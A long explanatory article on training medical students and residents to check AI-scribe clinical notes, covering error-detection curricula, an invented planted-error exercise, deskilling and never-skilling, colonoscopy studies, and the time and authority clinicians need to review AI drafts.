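Error detection means finding and correcting factual mistakes, omissions, hallucinations and misattributions (statements credited to the wrong person). Students would start learning it before their clerkships, the hospital and clinic placements in the later years of US medical school, and apply it during them. They could begin with annotated sample notes, then move to draft notes on simulated visits, with errors planted by a teacher. The measures are the share of errors the student detects and the accuracy of the corrections, both recorded by type of error.

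This scoring scheme does not include a false-alarm rate. A student who rewrote half of the draft could catch most of the planted errors but also damage many correct statements. Teachers can easily fix this by also counting changes to text that was already correct.

Clinical reconciliation means checking and correcting a draft's emphasis and reasoning. Trainees would start on it during clerkships and refine it in residency. They would receive a draft in which every fact is correct but a minor problem comes first, or the order of the findings suggests a different route to the diagnosis. They would reorganise the draft and explain their changes in writing. Teachers would mark the explanation against set criteria and measure how closely the revised note agrees with a reference version. This is harder to score than spotting a wrong dose, because two experienced doctors may reasonably rank a patient's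 problems differently. A low agreement score therefore does not always mean poor judgement.

Independent generation is the ability to write a sound note without AI, for example when the software fails or a patient does not agree to a recording. From clerkships through residency, trainees would regularly do "AI-off" exercises, seeing a simulated patient and writing the full note themselves. Teachers would mark these notes with the criteria they already use for documentation and follow each trainee's results over several years. The exercises are meant to preserve the ability, which Raka and colleagues assume trainees have gained before they start to review AI drafts.

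Trust calibration means matching reliance on a tool to how reliable it is in each case. Trainees would practise it on simulated visits after their clerkships or early in residency. Some visits would be easy for an AI scribe, such as a straightforward conversation with one patient. Harder ones would involve several speakers, a language other than English, an emergency or a rare condition. Trainees would decide whether to use, edit or override the draft, and teachers would compare their decisions with those of experts. Trainees would also rate their confidence in their review, then see how many errors they caught.

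A doctor's account of using decision support shows what good calibration can look like. In WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor in Boston, describes a patient on a ventilator whose test suggested streptococcal pneumonia. His team was ready to switch to a narrower antibiotic, but Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same result a few months earlier and wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection. He searched OpenEvidence and found that a false positive was possible. He read the whole answer and looked at the references before he kept the patient on broad antibiotics, and later tests supported the decision. Abdulnour knew the patient and had a specific doubt before he consulted the tool, while a new resident might have had neither advantage. The example also concerns advice, whereas the exercises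 that Raka and colleagues propose cover only notes.

The order of the domains follows cognitive load theory, which holds that beginners learn better when they are not given too much at once. Error detection comes first because students can compare statements with known facts. Clinical reconciliation comes next and adds judgements about importance. Trust calibration comes last because trainees need to know what an accurate review looks like before they can decide how much review a draft needs. Within each domain the tasks get harder, and trainees return to them at intervals instead of completing them in a single block.

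Simulation suits this plan because teachers can give every trainee the same visit, plant errors and measure the results without risk to patients. Many teaching hospitals already have simulation centres, although access varies. But a simulation centre cannot easily reproduce the pressure of a full clinic, and a student who checks well with fifteen minutes to spare may do worse with only two. Mayer, who helps direct AI education at New York University's medical school, says in HealthTech's *Training the Next Generation of Clinicians in the EHR* (2026) that trainees cannot learn how time affects their use of electronic records until they reach residency.

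### One exercise from start to finish

This invented exercise follows the design that Raka and colleagues propose. A medical student sees an actor trained to give every student the same history. The actor plays a 67-year-old patient who has felt dizzy on standing up for two weeks, and a second actor plays her daughter. Three weeks ago, a clinic raised the patient's dose of ramipril, a drug that lowers blood pressure. She also takes ibuprofen for a painful knee and mentions that her stools have been black for four days. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, which can cause both black stools and dizziness. The student tells her to go to hospital for a blood test that day.

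An AI scribe records the visit and drafts a note. Before the student sees the draft, the teacher checks it against the recording and corrects the scribe's errors, because otherwise nobody would know how many it contained. The teacher then plants ten errors, ranging from obvious to subtle, and leaves 40 correct statements unchanged. The student has fifteen minutes to correct the draft from memory and is not told how many errors there are.

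| What happened in the visit | What the draft contains | Type of error | Student's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is 67 | "76-year-old woman" | Wrong detail | Corrected |
| Her right knee hurts | "Left knee pain" | Wrong detail | Corrected |
| Nobody takes an X-ray | "Chest X-ray today: normal" | Hallucination | Corrected |
| The daughter says that she herself has migraines | "Patient has a history of migraine" | Misattribution | Corrected |
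| A clinic raised ramipril from 5 mg to 10 mg | "Ramipril reduced from 10 mg to 5 mg" | Wrong detail | Noticed, but corrected wrongly |
| The student does not examine the abdomen | "Abdomen soft, not tender" | Hallucination | Missed |
| The daughter says that her mother never misses a tablet | "Patient reports never missing a tablet" | Misattribution | Missed |
| The student asks for a blood test "today" | "Blood test at hospital", with no date | Omission | Missed |
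| The patient takes ibuprofen | No ibuprofen in the list of medicines | Omission | Missed |
| The patient has had black stools for four days | No mention of black stools | Omission | Missed |

The student makes nine changes. Five concern planted errors, and four alter statements that were already right, including a blood pressure reading that she misremembers. After she hands in the note, the teacher reveals that there were ten planted errors and asks how many she thinks she caught. She answers nine, because she felt sure of every change she made.

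Her hit rate was five in ten. She caught all three wrong details, one of two hallucinations, one of two misattributions and none of the three omissions. Four of her five corrections were right. The fifth was in the ramipril line, where she saw that something was wrong but wrote "10 mg, unchanged", which hides the recent increase in a drug that can itself cause dizziness. Her false-alarm rate was four in 40, or 10%. She believed she had caught 90% of the errors, 40 percentage points more than she had.

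Which errors she missed matters more than the total of five. Her corrected note describes a dizzy woman who takes a blood pressure drug and is waiting for a blood test. It omits the ibuprofen, the black stools and the urgency. A colleague reading it could reasonably lower the ramipril and let the test wait until the following week.

One draft is enough to show that the student was overconfident. If she had a 90% chance of catching each error, she would catch five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 drafts. The same draft is much weaker evidence that she is especially bad at catching omissions, because someone who catches half of all omissions would still miss three in a row one time in eight. The teacher needs results from several drafts before drawing conclusions from the scores for each type of error.

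Before giving advice in the debriefing, the teacher asks the student how she checked the draft, as in DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainees who use AI. The student explains that she read from the top and asked herself whether she remembered each line. The teacher then asks which of the patient's symptoms worried her most, and she names the black stools at once. She had remembered them but had never looked for them in the draft.

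The teacher prepares several short drafts, some with one or two omissions and some with no errors, so that the student cannot assume something is always missing. Before opening each draft, the student lists the findings that matter most for the patient's safety, then searches the draft for each one. Afterward she again estimates how well she did. The goal is to bring her estimates closer to her results. For some students this means raising the estimates, since a student who caught nine errors but believed she had caught five might waste time rechecking sound notes.

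### How close this comes to deliberate practice

Deliberate practice is repeated work on a defined part of a skill, with increasing difficulty and immediate feedback. Raka and colleagues' plan for error detection has most of these features, though they do not use the term. The student works on one kind of error at a time, the errors become subtler, and the teacher can show her within minutes what she missed.

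The plan is weakest on repetition. Raka and colleagues recommend returning to each skill at intervals, but they do not specify how many drafts a trainee should check, how often, or what score is good enough. A simulated visit needs actors, a room and a teacher, so a school may manage only a few per student each year. Sample notes with planted errors are much easier to repeat. If the notes come with a transcript, students can check dozens on their own and get their scores automatically. However, they would not practise checking a draft against their own memory of a patient, so a sensible course would probably use many written drafts and a few simulated visits.

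The other domains fit the definition less well. In clinical reconciliation, feedback depends on a teacher's judgement and takes longer to give. The AI-off exercises mainly maintain an ability. Raka and colleagues want difficulty to rise within every domain, but they do not say how these exercises would become harder. In trust calibration, trainees get quick feedback on their confidence, but their decisions to use or override a draft can only be compared with the opinions of experts, who may disagree.

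Supporters of more unaided writing also appeal to deliberate practice. Shafazand and colleagues list it among the parts of learning that may suffer if students stop writing notes, and Rehman stresses that documentation takes repeated practice and feedback. Looking for planted errors takes time that trainees could spend writing.

### An untested plan for changing tools

Raka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework. The choice of domains, their order, the measures and the use of simulation for both teaching and research all need evidence. They describe the skills as teachable but leave the question of whether training improves error detection to future trials. They also want to know whether working with scribes weakens trainees' ability to write unaided, and when trainees should start reviewing drafts. They designed the framework for the United States, and other countries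 would have to adapt it.

Research on teaching about AI offers little guidance so far on how to teach checking. Taheri and colleagues reviewed 36 papers and found that few evaluated a course with objective tests before and after. The clearest US example was a certificate course in radiology, in which average scores on a knowledge test rose from 37% to 73%. Knowing more about AI may help someone check its output, but the test did not measure how well participants could do so.

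Another objection is that the tools will change faster than the teaching. If students learn that AI scribes confuse speakers and struggle with languages other than English, a new model may soon make the lesson out of date. They might then waste effort checking for errors that have become rare and overlook new ones.

Raka and colleagues reply that most of the framework does not depend on a particular model. As long as AI writes notes and people review them, somebody has to find the remaining errors, judge the emphasis and be able to reason without help. They accept that lessons on how much to trust the tools will go out of date. Teachers may now need to warn trainees against trusting scribes too much, and later against distrusting them out of habit. They compare this with software engineering, where programmers first reviewed AI suggestions line by line and now increasingly check the finished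 result of a longer task. They conclude that trainees should learn how to adjust their trust when a tool changes rather than memorise a list of its faults.

This reply is convincing about the aims of the training, but teachers would have to keep collecting errors from current scribes and replacing old exercises. Better scribes would also make the training less efficient. An invented draft with ten errors gives a student plenty of practice, but it would resemble real work less as scribes improved, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If only one draft in ten contained an error, a student would have to check about 100 drafts to encounter ten errors.

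## The case for learning to write notes without AI first

A student can spot a wrong age in a practice draft by comparing two numbers. It is harder to notice that a draft about back pain leaves out weight loss, because the student must already know that weight loss matters. Supporters of unaided writing believe trainees gain much of this knowledge by writing notes themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore want trainees to use AI scribes only after showing they can write a sound note alone.

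### What trainees may learn by writing

Trainees have traditionally struggled with their first notes, and Chen and colleagues think the struggle is useful. They draw on "desirable difficulties", obstacles that slow learners down but help them understand the material more deeply. A student who has to summarise a long conversation on one page must decide what the main problem is, which findings support it and what to leave out. When an AI scribe drafts the note, the student sees a summary before trying to make those decisions.

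Chen and colleagues mention a similar worry among early critics of writing, who warned that it would weaken memory. Doctors have since relied on dictation devices, templates and copy-and-paste for parts of their documentation. Chen and colleagues regard AI as different because it can take over the thinking as well as the recording.

A reviewer almost certainly needs clinical reasoning, but trainees may not have to write notes to acquire it, because they also reason when they examine patients, present cases and answer a senior doctor's questions. Bowker and colleagues observed trainees without a comparison group, so their study cannot settle whether writing notes is necessary.

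Writing notes may also be a poor exercise in reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Colicchio and Cimino, which suggests that electronic notes often fail to show how clinicians connect a patient's problems, treatments and goals. A trainee who fills in a template may practise little reasoning even without AI. Chen and colleagues respond by emphasising the assessment and plan, where the writer must explain what is wrong and what to do about it. If most of the benefit comes from those sections, a residency programme could let a scribe draft the history while trainees write the assessment themselves. This would be a compromise, because Chen and colleagues want trainees to master the whole note first.

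### Deciding when a trainee is ready

Chen and colleagues propose that supervisors judge readiness by watching how trainees document their work. The supervisor would then make an entrustment decision, a judgement about whether a trainee can do a task without close supervision. The standard would be whether the trainee can achieve all four aims of the note independently. The checks in this table are illustrations of how a supervisor might apply it:

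| Aim of the note | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Remind the author | A month later, the trainee can use the note to explain why they chose the treatment |
| Inform colleagues | A doctor who has never met the patient can take over from the note alone |
| Serve as a legal and administrative record | The note includes the important things that happened and nothing that did not |
| Explain care to the patient | The patient can read the plan and say what to do next |

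A good AI draft could pass the last three checks even if the trainee had barely thought about the patient. The first is harder to pass, because a note can only remind trainees of reasoning they did themselves. This is a good reason to watch trainees at work and question them instead of only marking their finished notes.

The proposal does not specify how many notes a supervisor should observe or what score is good enough. Too low a standard would make the decision a formality, while too high a standard would make residents wait longer for a tool that may save them considerable time. A resident's readiness can also vary with the type of case. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with extensive general experience may still know little about a particular kind of case. A resident who is ready to use a scribe for chest infections may not be ready to use one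 in a psychiatric clinic, so a single decision for all settings could be misleading.

Trainees who pass would still need more training. Chen and colleagues also want programmes to test whether trainees can find omissions and hallucinations, verify a draft independently and recognise bias, such as stereotyped language and speech-recognition errors that affect patients with limited English. The researchers who ran the 48-resident pilot at Johns Hopkins also recommend structured teaching about AI.

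### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI can harm a clinician's skills. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. A GP who wrote good assessments for twenty years might find it difficult to write one unaided after several years of editing AI drafts. Never-skilling is failing to develop the skill, as might happen to a resident who has used an AI scribe since medical school. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. If drafts keep attributing tiredness to stress, a trainee may start to do the same when writing notes without AI.

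Learning to write notes without AI first mainly addresses never-skilling. It doesn't guarantee that an experienced doctor will keep the skill, and mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. Clinicians who have learned to write well may still recognise more of the AI's mistakes.

Ke and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of never-skilling in a *Nature Medicine* perspective, *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*. According to OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, Ke and colleagues call competence that is present only while the AI is available "false proficiency". A resident might sign notes that look excellent for a year, then be unable to write an adequate one when the AI scribe fails. Marking the signed notes would not reveal this, which is one reason to include "AI-off" exercises in training.

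Cottingham (2026), a news feature, reports that Liu and his team think never-skilling happens in three ways. Students may fail to develop clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. They may also stop monitoring their own reasoning and noticing when they are uncertain. All three would make them worse at checking drafts as well as at writing notes.

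The evidence for never-skilling is mostly indirect. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, describes the argument in the *Nature Medicine* perspective as theoretical, with some early support from outside clinical work. The argument draws partly on the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance which helps beginners can become redundant or disruptive once they know more. That finding also suggests that a good AI note could serve as a worked example for beginners, provided they study it and still have to write one themselves.

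Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about AI and skills. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, they compare AI in orthopaedics with calculators, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They cite a study in which radiology residents using an AI tool made fewer errors in scoring lung disease and agreed with one another more often. These results are for residents who had the tool, so they do not rule out false proficiency. Oettl and colleagues also consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. Their calculator comparison fits the case for writing first too, since children usually learn some arithmetic before they rely on a calculator.

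### How a supervisor can question a draft

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching) for supervising trainees who use AI. It adapts an older way of teaching clinical reasoning and is meant for what they call an AI interaction, when a tool gives a judgement whose origin the user cannot trace. Reading an assessment written by an AI scribe can be such an interaction.

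In this invented case, a resident has seen a 48-year-old woman who has been tired for three months. The patient sleeps badly, has a demanding new job and mentions that her periods have become heavy. "It's probably stress," she says. The scribe's draft records all of this correctly. Its assessment is "fatigue, likely stress-related", and its plan is advice about sleep. The resident brings the draft to her supervisor to countersign.

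The supervisor begins with diagnosis, asking the resident to describe the patient without looking at the screen and to say what she had thought was wrong before she read the draft. AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from a US society of allergy specialists, describes this as asking the learner to "think out loud". The resident admits that she had not reached a view when the patient left, and that stress seemed a reasonable explanation once she read it in the draft. When the supervisor asks where the idea came from, she realises that only the patient had suggested it.

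Next he asks her for evidence for and against stress, and asks how she checked that line of the draft. She had searched the transcript and found the word "stress". As she goes through the history again, she says that heavy periods can cause iron deficiency, which can make people tired, and that she has not ordered a blood test.

For feedback, the supervisor first asks what she would do differently, then gives his own opinion. She says she stopped thinking about the cause when she saw a plausible one on the page. He agrees, and adds that her own questions had brought out the most important fact. The teaching step covers medicine and the use of AI. They discuss how to investigate tiredness, and she arranges the blood test. For the next week, she will write her own one-line assessment before she opens each draft.

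Her new routine resembles the "centaur" style described in *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the method. A centaur gives some tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task and refines its output step by step. The summary advises working as a centaur on risky or uncertain tasks and as a cyborg on well-defined tasks with little risk. As a centaur, the resident could write the assessment herself and let the scribe record the history.

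Hunton and colleagues suggest asking trainees what they included in a prompt to an AI tool and what they might have left out. An ambient scribe works from the conversation, so there may be no typed prompt. A supervisor could instead ask what the resident noticed or thought but did not say aloud.

The supervisor found the problem only because he asked about the resident's reasoning. Every fact in the history was correct, and the transcript appeared to support the assessment. A supervisor cannot hold this conversation about every patient. Oettl and colleagues also observe that some supervisors may know less about AI than their trainees. Quinn argues that teachers do not need to be the most skilled users of AI, because they mainly contribute clinical reasoning and judgement. The supervisor in this example needed to know the causes of tiredness but very little about language models.

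### The Yale students who wrote first

The trial mentioned earlier, in which medical students wrote a note before seeing an AI version, took place at Yale. In May 2025, all 104 of the school's first-year students took a practical exam with actors playing patients. They had 45 minutes for each of two cases, then 48 hours to submit a note on whichever case they saw second. Their earlier training in writing notes was a nine-minute video, a short handout and feedback on at least two notes.

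In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, researchers used a commercial scribe to produce a note from the recording of each student's consultation. Forty-seven students volunteered to see the AI note after submitting their own, and to write a revision using both. They received a $25 meal voucher. Eight fourth-year students scored the notes without knowing who had taken part or which notes were revisions. They used ten elements of QNOTE, a scheme that scores clinical notes as 0 (unacceptable), 50 (partially acceptable) or 100 (fully acceptable).

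The table shows the 47 volunteers' average scores on four of the ten elements:

| Part of the note | Student's own note | Revised note |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| History of the present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Plan | 81.9 | 76.6 |

The chief complaint was the only element with a notable change (P = .05). Fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. With ten elements compared, one result at this level could easily arise by chance, but the AI notes are also a plausible cause. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which only eight of the 47 AI notes gave in that section. Some students may have copied the shorter wording and lost the duration they had originally included.

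In a survey afterwards, 26 of the 47 students agreed that the AI note had left out important details. Thirty-one thought such a note would be helpful as a first draft, while ten thought regular use might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note.

Weaker students appeared to benefit. Of the 12 with the lowest overall scores on their own notes, nine improved after seeing the AI version. The Yale researchers conclude that scribes could help students write better notes, especially weaker students. They also suggest that it may be bad teaching to keep students away from a technology they will almost certainly meet in practice. This counts against a simple ban, but the evidence is weak. Two-thirds of the students with the highest scores did worse on the revised note, and both changes could partly be regression to the mean. Students who score unusually low or high on one note tend to score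 closer to the average on the next, even if their ability hasn't changed.

The study was not randomised, the 47 students chose to take part, and none of the 104 began with an AI draft, so the study cannot show whether writing first protected them. Each student wrote up only one case, and the study did not test whether anyone became better or worse at writing later notes. The researchers did not score the AI notes separately, so it is unclear how much a student could have gained by copying one. The original notes were labelled "human-only", but students could use any resources available to them, so some could have consulted another AI tool before seeing the scribe's note.

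The results suggest that first-year students can write fairly good notes on a simulated patient after little training, if they have two days to do it. A programme that required students to write unaided first might therefore not have to delay their use of AI scribes for years. That would depend on whether supervisors accepted this standard or wanted to see the same quality at the end of a busy clinic.

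### What colonoscopy can show

The best-known direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths during the procedure. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 colonoscopies that the doctors did before the software was introduced with 648 that they did without its help in the three months afterwards. They found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

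The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any loss of skill would be deskilling, not never-skilling. But the two groups of patients differed, and the analysis could adjust only for differences the researchers had measured. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how many growths they find. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats findings from before-and-after studies like this one as a signal that needs further testing.

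A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
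|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Without it, their detection rate showed no clear change from the first period to the last, after adjusting for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34). The group's unadjusted average was higher in the last period because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each. Judging these doctors by their results with AI would therefore have overestimated what they could do unaided.

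The two studies are difficult to compare because they used different software and counted different growths. Doctors in Poland were also still doing some colonoscopies with AI when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas in Norway the AI period had ended. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

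Neither study shows how scribes affect a doctor's ability to write or check notes. Finding a polyp is a visual task, and the doctor keeps searching while the software runs. A doctor with a scribe may stop composing notes altogether and so could lose more practice, but still interviews patients and makes decisions about them. Essay writing is a closer comparison in some respects. Chen and colleagues cite early research suggesting that people who write with a language model may remember less of their text and be less able to reproduce it. However, those people were not writing about a patient they had just seen.

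Researchers could study scribes much as the Norwegian trial studied colonoscopy. Doctors would write several notes unaided before they started using a scribe and again after some months, and assessors would score both sets without knowing which was which. Having the doctors check drafts with planted errors both times would show whether their ability to check had changed too.

### What should come first

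Those who want trainees to write notes without AI first and those who want to teach checking agree on much. Chen and colleagues want trainees to learn to find errors in AI notes, and Raka and colleagues include unaided writing among their four domains. Raka and colleagues link each domain to one of the risks that Abdulnour and colleagues describe. They present error detection as a remedy for never-skilling, whereas Chen and colleagues would try to prevent never-skilling by delaying trainees' use of AI scribes.

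The main disagreement is about timing. Raka and colleagues would introduce error detection before hospital placements and assume that students can already write a note by then, whereas Chen and colleagues want proof that they can. The difference is smaller if students practise on prepared drafts. A student can look for planted errors one day and write a full note unaided the next, and neither exercise requires a scribe in a real consultation. The proof Chen and colleagues want matters most when the scribe would replace notes students would otherwise write.

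"Writing first" can also mean drafting an individual note before consulting AI. The AAMC reports Cho's guidance that students should use their own brains first and check AI second. *Writing as formation* similarly proposes that trainees complete a draft of a research paper before using AI to revise it. The Yale students followed this order. It gives trainees writing practice and a second version to compare with their own, but it removes most of the time savings that hospitals buy scribes for. It therefore suits selected teaching cases better than every patient in a clinic.

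*Flight rules for clinical AI* is closer to Chen and colleagues' position, and suggests that trainees should perhaps have basic competence before they get access to AI in clinical care. Hospitals may find this hard to enforce, because a student on placement may work with a senior doctor who uses an AI scribe for every consultation, and would then read its drafts even without an account.

The Yale researchers call for randomised trials that compare, over time, students who start from an AI draft with students who write first. To settle the disagreement about checking, such a trial would need to test both groups on writing notes unaided and on finding errors planted in AI drafts. If the students who started from drafts did as well as the others on both tests, there would be little reason to delay students' use of AI scribes. If they found the planted errors but wrote poor notes, medical schools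 would have to decide how much the ability to write notes still matters for its own sake.

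## The case that time, access and authority matter more than skill

Another view is that many reviewers already know enough to check a draft, but lack the time, information or authority to do it properly. If so, clinicians who have been taught to check drafts, or made to write unaided first, will still miss errors or be unable to correct the ones they notice.

### A discharge summary without reasons

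*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion that a clinician in a rehabilitation unit started on Reddit. A hospital had referred a patient with an AI-generated discharge summary that was well written and listed the medicines the hospital had started. It did not explain the unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, a drug used mainly to prevent seizures. It also did not mention whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The list added little because the medication record already showed what the patient had received.

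The clinician's next step depends on the missing reason for the prescription. If the patient had a seizure, stopping the drug could bring on another. But some anticonvulsants also relieve nerve pain, and doctors sometimes give them for a limited time after a head injury to prevent a first seizure. In those cases the clinician might be able to reduce the dose gradually.

This reader had the skill to see that the reasoning was missing. Someone would have to search the hospital's notes or reach a doctor who had treated the patient to recover it. Atiku and colleagues call this "reconstructive verification". It usually takes longer than correcting a wrong number, and it fails if nobody wrote the reason down. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI summary can't be better than the progress notes it draws on.

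A doctor who knew the patient could probably have added the reason in one sentence before the summary left the hospital. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that AI scribes can pass this kind of work on to people who were not there and are least able to find out what happened. For example, a scribe might turn a tentative discussion into a definite plan that contradicts the clinician's orders, and a colleague or administrator would then have to work out which was right. Preston and colleagues present this as a plausible risk and have no figures on how often it happens.

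### When responsibility exceeds the means

Atiku and colleagues define oversight asymmetry as a condition in which a particular person must verify and correct an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. They diagnose it by comparing five elements:

| Element | What to find out | The rehabilitation case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who must check the text or answer for it? | The clinician is answerable for continuing the treatment |
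| Verification demand | How much work does a proper check take? | Someone has to find out why the hospital chose these drugs and doses |
| Access | Can the reviewer reach the necessary records and knowledge? | The clinician has the list of drugs but not the reasoning |
| Time | Does the reviewer have enough time for the check? | Unknown |
| Authority | Can the reviewer get a problem corrected? | Unknown for the summary itself |

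The label "asymmetric" applies when someone has a real duty to verify the output, but a serious shortage of access, time or authority (any one is enough) prevents them from detecting, correcting or reporting a problem, or from signing with good reason. An AI error, a complaint about workload or an instruction to check the draft is not enough by itself. The same task can therefore be reasonable in one clinic and asymmetric in another.

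The rehabilitation case probably meets this test, but not certainly. If a five-minute call to the hospital would have supplied the reason, and the clinician had time to make it, then the clinician had adequate means. The clinician's formal duty was also to continue the treatment safely, which is different from a duty to approve the summary.

Two cases without AI show how much authority Atiku and colleagues think oversight requires. In a neonatal intensive care unit, nurses and doctors considered a baby's discharge unsafe, but it went ahead after another department approved it. Every nurse declined to sign, so the nurse manager completed the paperwork. The staff had recognised a risk but had no effective way to act on it. In the other case, a paediatric nurse practitioner was sometimes the only clinician to see a patient on a given day but could not approve a discharge alone. A senior doctor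 had to review the patient immediately before the patient left. The nurse practitioner had less authority than responsibility, but could always get a decision from someone who had the authority. Atiku and colleagues count this as distributed oversight that works.

They also found a counterexample in one clinician who always read the AI summaries of patients' records, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing. This clinician estimated that the tool had at least halved the time needed. Others discussing the same tool valued its links from each statement to the original note, although a link cannot show reasoning that the note never contained.

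### What 64 Reddit threads can support

Atiku and colleagues looked for Reddit discussions that covered AI documentation, newborn care and discharge together, and found almost none. They then widened the question and compared two largely separate sets of discussions, one about discharge and the other about AI in documentation and communication. They did not observe any hospital using AI to discharge newborns.

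The study included 64 threads from 2021 to April 2026, with 2,848 comments from 1,723 accounts. Only seven threads were in the AI documentation and communication group, and four of those provide the main evidence about checking AI text. The finding about missing clinical reasoning comes mostly from the rehabilitation thread. A later audit found that 15 of the 64 threads should not have passed the initial screening, although none of them contributed to the results.

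The neonatal discussions show why a discharge summary can be hard to verify. In one, nurses persuaded a doctor to leave a baby's feeding tube in for another day. If nobody recorded what the nurses had observed at the bedside, an AI summary drawn from the notes would omit it, and a reviewer would have to ask the nurses or parents about it. Atiku and colleagues infer this from the two sets of discussions together, and it has not been tested in a working system.

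Anyone can post on Reddit, and the researchers could not confirm that the contributors were clinicians. People with unusual or frustrating experiences may also be more likely to post. But the researchers left their new concept out of the search terms and the first round of coding, which reduced the risk of finding only what they expected. The study gives hospitals useful questions, but it cannot show how common oversight asymmetry is or whether lack of time causes more missed errors than lack of skill.

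### The burden of review

Ohde, Rost and Overgaard make a similar argument in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content* (NEJM AI, 2025). According to Swenson's summary in OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care*, they question whether human review is a sufficient safeguard for AI in healthcare. Reviewing AI text is mentally demanding and shifts accountability towards the clinician. They recommend making the tools easier to use, sharing responsibility, and having the parties involved work together on the evidence that a tool is safe.

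Preston and colleagues explain why hospitals may underestimate this burden. Hospitals introduce scribes to save time, so a slow, careful check can look like an unnecessary delay. Clinicians may feel pressure to finish quickly even if nobody tells them to.

Preston and colleagues go further, citing cross-industry research that they say suggests neither training nor accountability is a viable remedy for automation bias. If this is correct, it is a serious objection to relying on courses in checking. However, their paper is a commentary and cites only one source for the claim. Automation bias is also only one reason people miss errors. A student who does not know that black stools can indicate bleeding needs to learn it, however sceptical they are of the software.

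People who make this case think hospitals that rely on review should design it as a safety-critical task, deciding when clinicians will check drafts, how long they will have, what they can check against and how they should resolve conflicts between the note and the orders. Hospitals could also reconsider whether the AI scribe should write the whole note. In some settings, clinicians might write the important judgements themselves and use the software to organise or recall information.

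### How many minutes there are to spend

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), the study of 8,581 clinicians mentioned earlier, compared 1,809 who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic centres. After statistical adjustment, those with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled patient care. One extra minute of reading on each of 13 notes would use up almost all of that difference.

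Raka and colleagues cite a saving of 94 minutes for residents, but that figure is for a different measure, time spent on documentation. Residents' total time in the record fell by 114 minutes.

| Clinicians with a scribe | Total record time saved per 8 scheduled hours | Documentation time saved per 8 scheduled hours | Total record time saved per note, if there are 16 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.4 minutes | 16.0 minutes | 50 seconds |
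| Primary care | 25.0 minutes | 26.9 minutes | 1 minute 34 seconds |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 21.3 minutes | 27.3 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Residents | 113.9 minutes | 94.4 minutes | 7 minutes 7 seconds |

The last column assumes half-hour appointments, because the study reports visits per week but not notes per eight hours. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a clinician can read about 200 words in 50 seconds. That might cover the assessment and plan, but would leave little time to search a transcript for omissions.

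These savings already account for any checking that clinicians did in the record, so the calculation covers only additional checking. It also divides the saving among all notes, including those written without the scribe. Only about 32% of clinicians with a scribe used it for at least half of their visits, so the saving per AI draft was probably larger.

Residents appear to have much more time to spare, but their figures are less reliable. Only 37 residents in the study had a scribe. Their total record time fell by an unadjusted average of 1.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for residents without a scribe, so the 114-minute saving depends heavily on the statistical model. The evidence for a saving in documentation time is stronger, because the unadjusted average fell by about 75 minutes for residents with a scribe and only about four minutes for the others.

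The time saved differed in other studies. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe spent 2.4 fewer minutes in the record per appointment than a control group, so they could spend an extra minute reading and still save time. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, reports a much smaller effect among 3,442 physicians. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users, so the reduction was only 12 seconds greater for scribe users.

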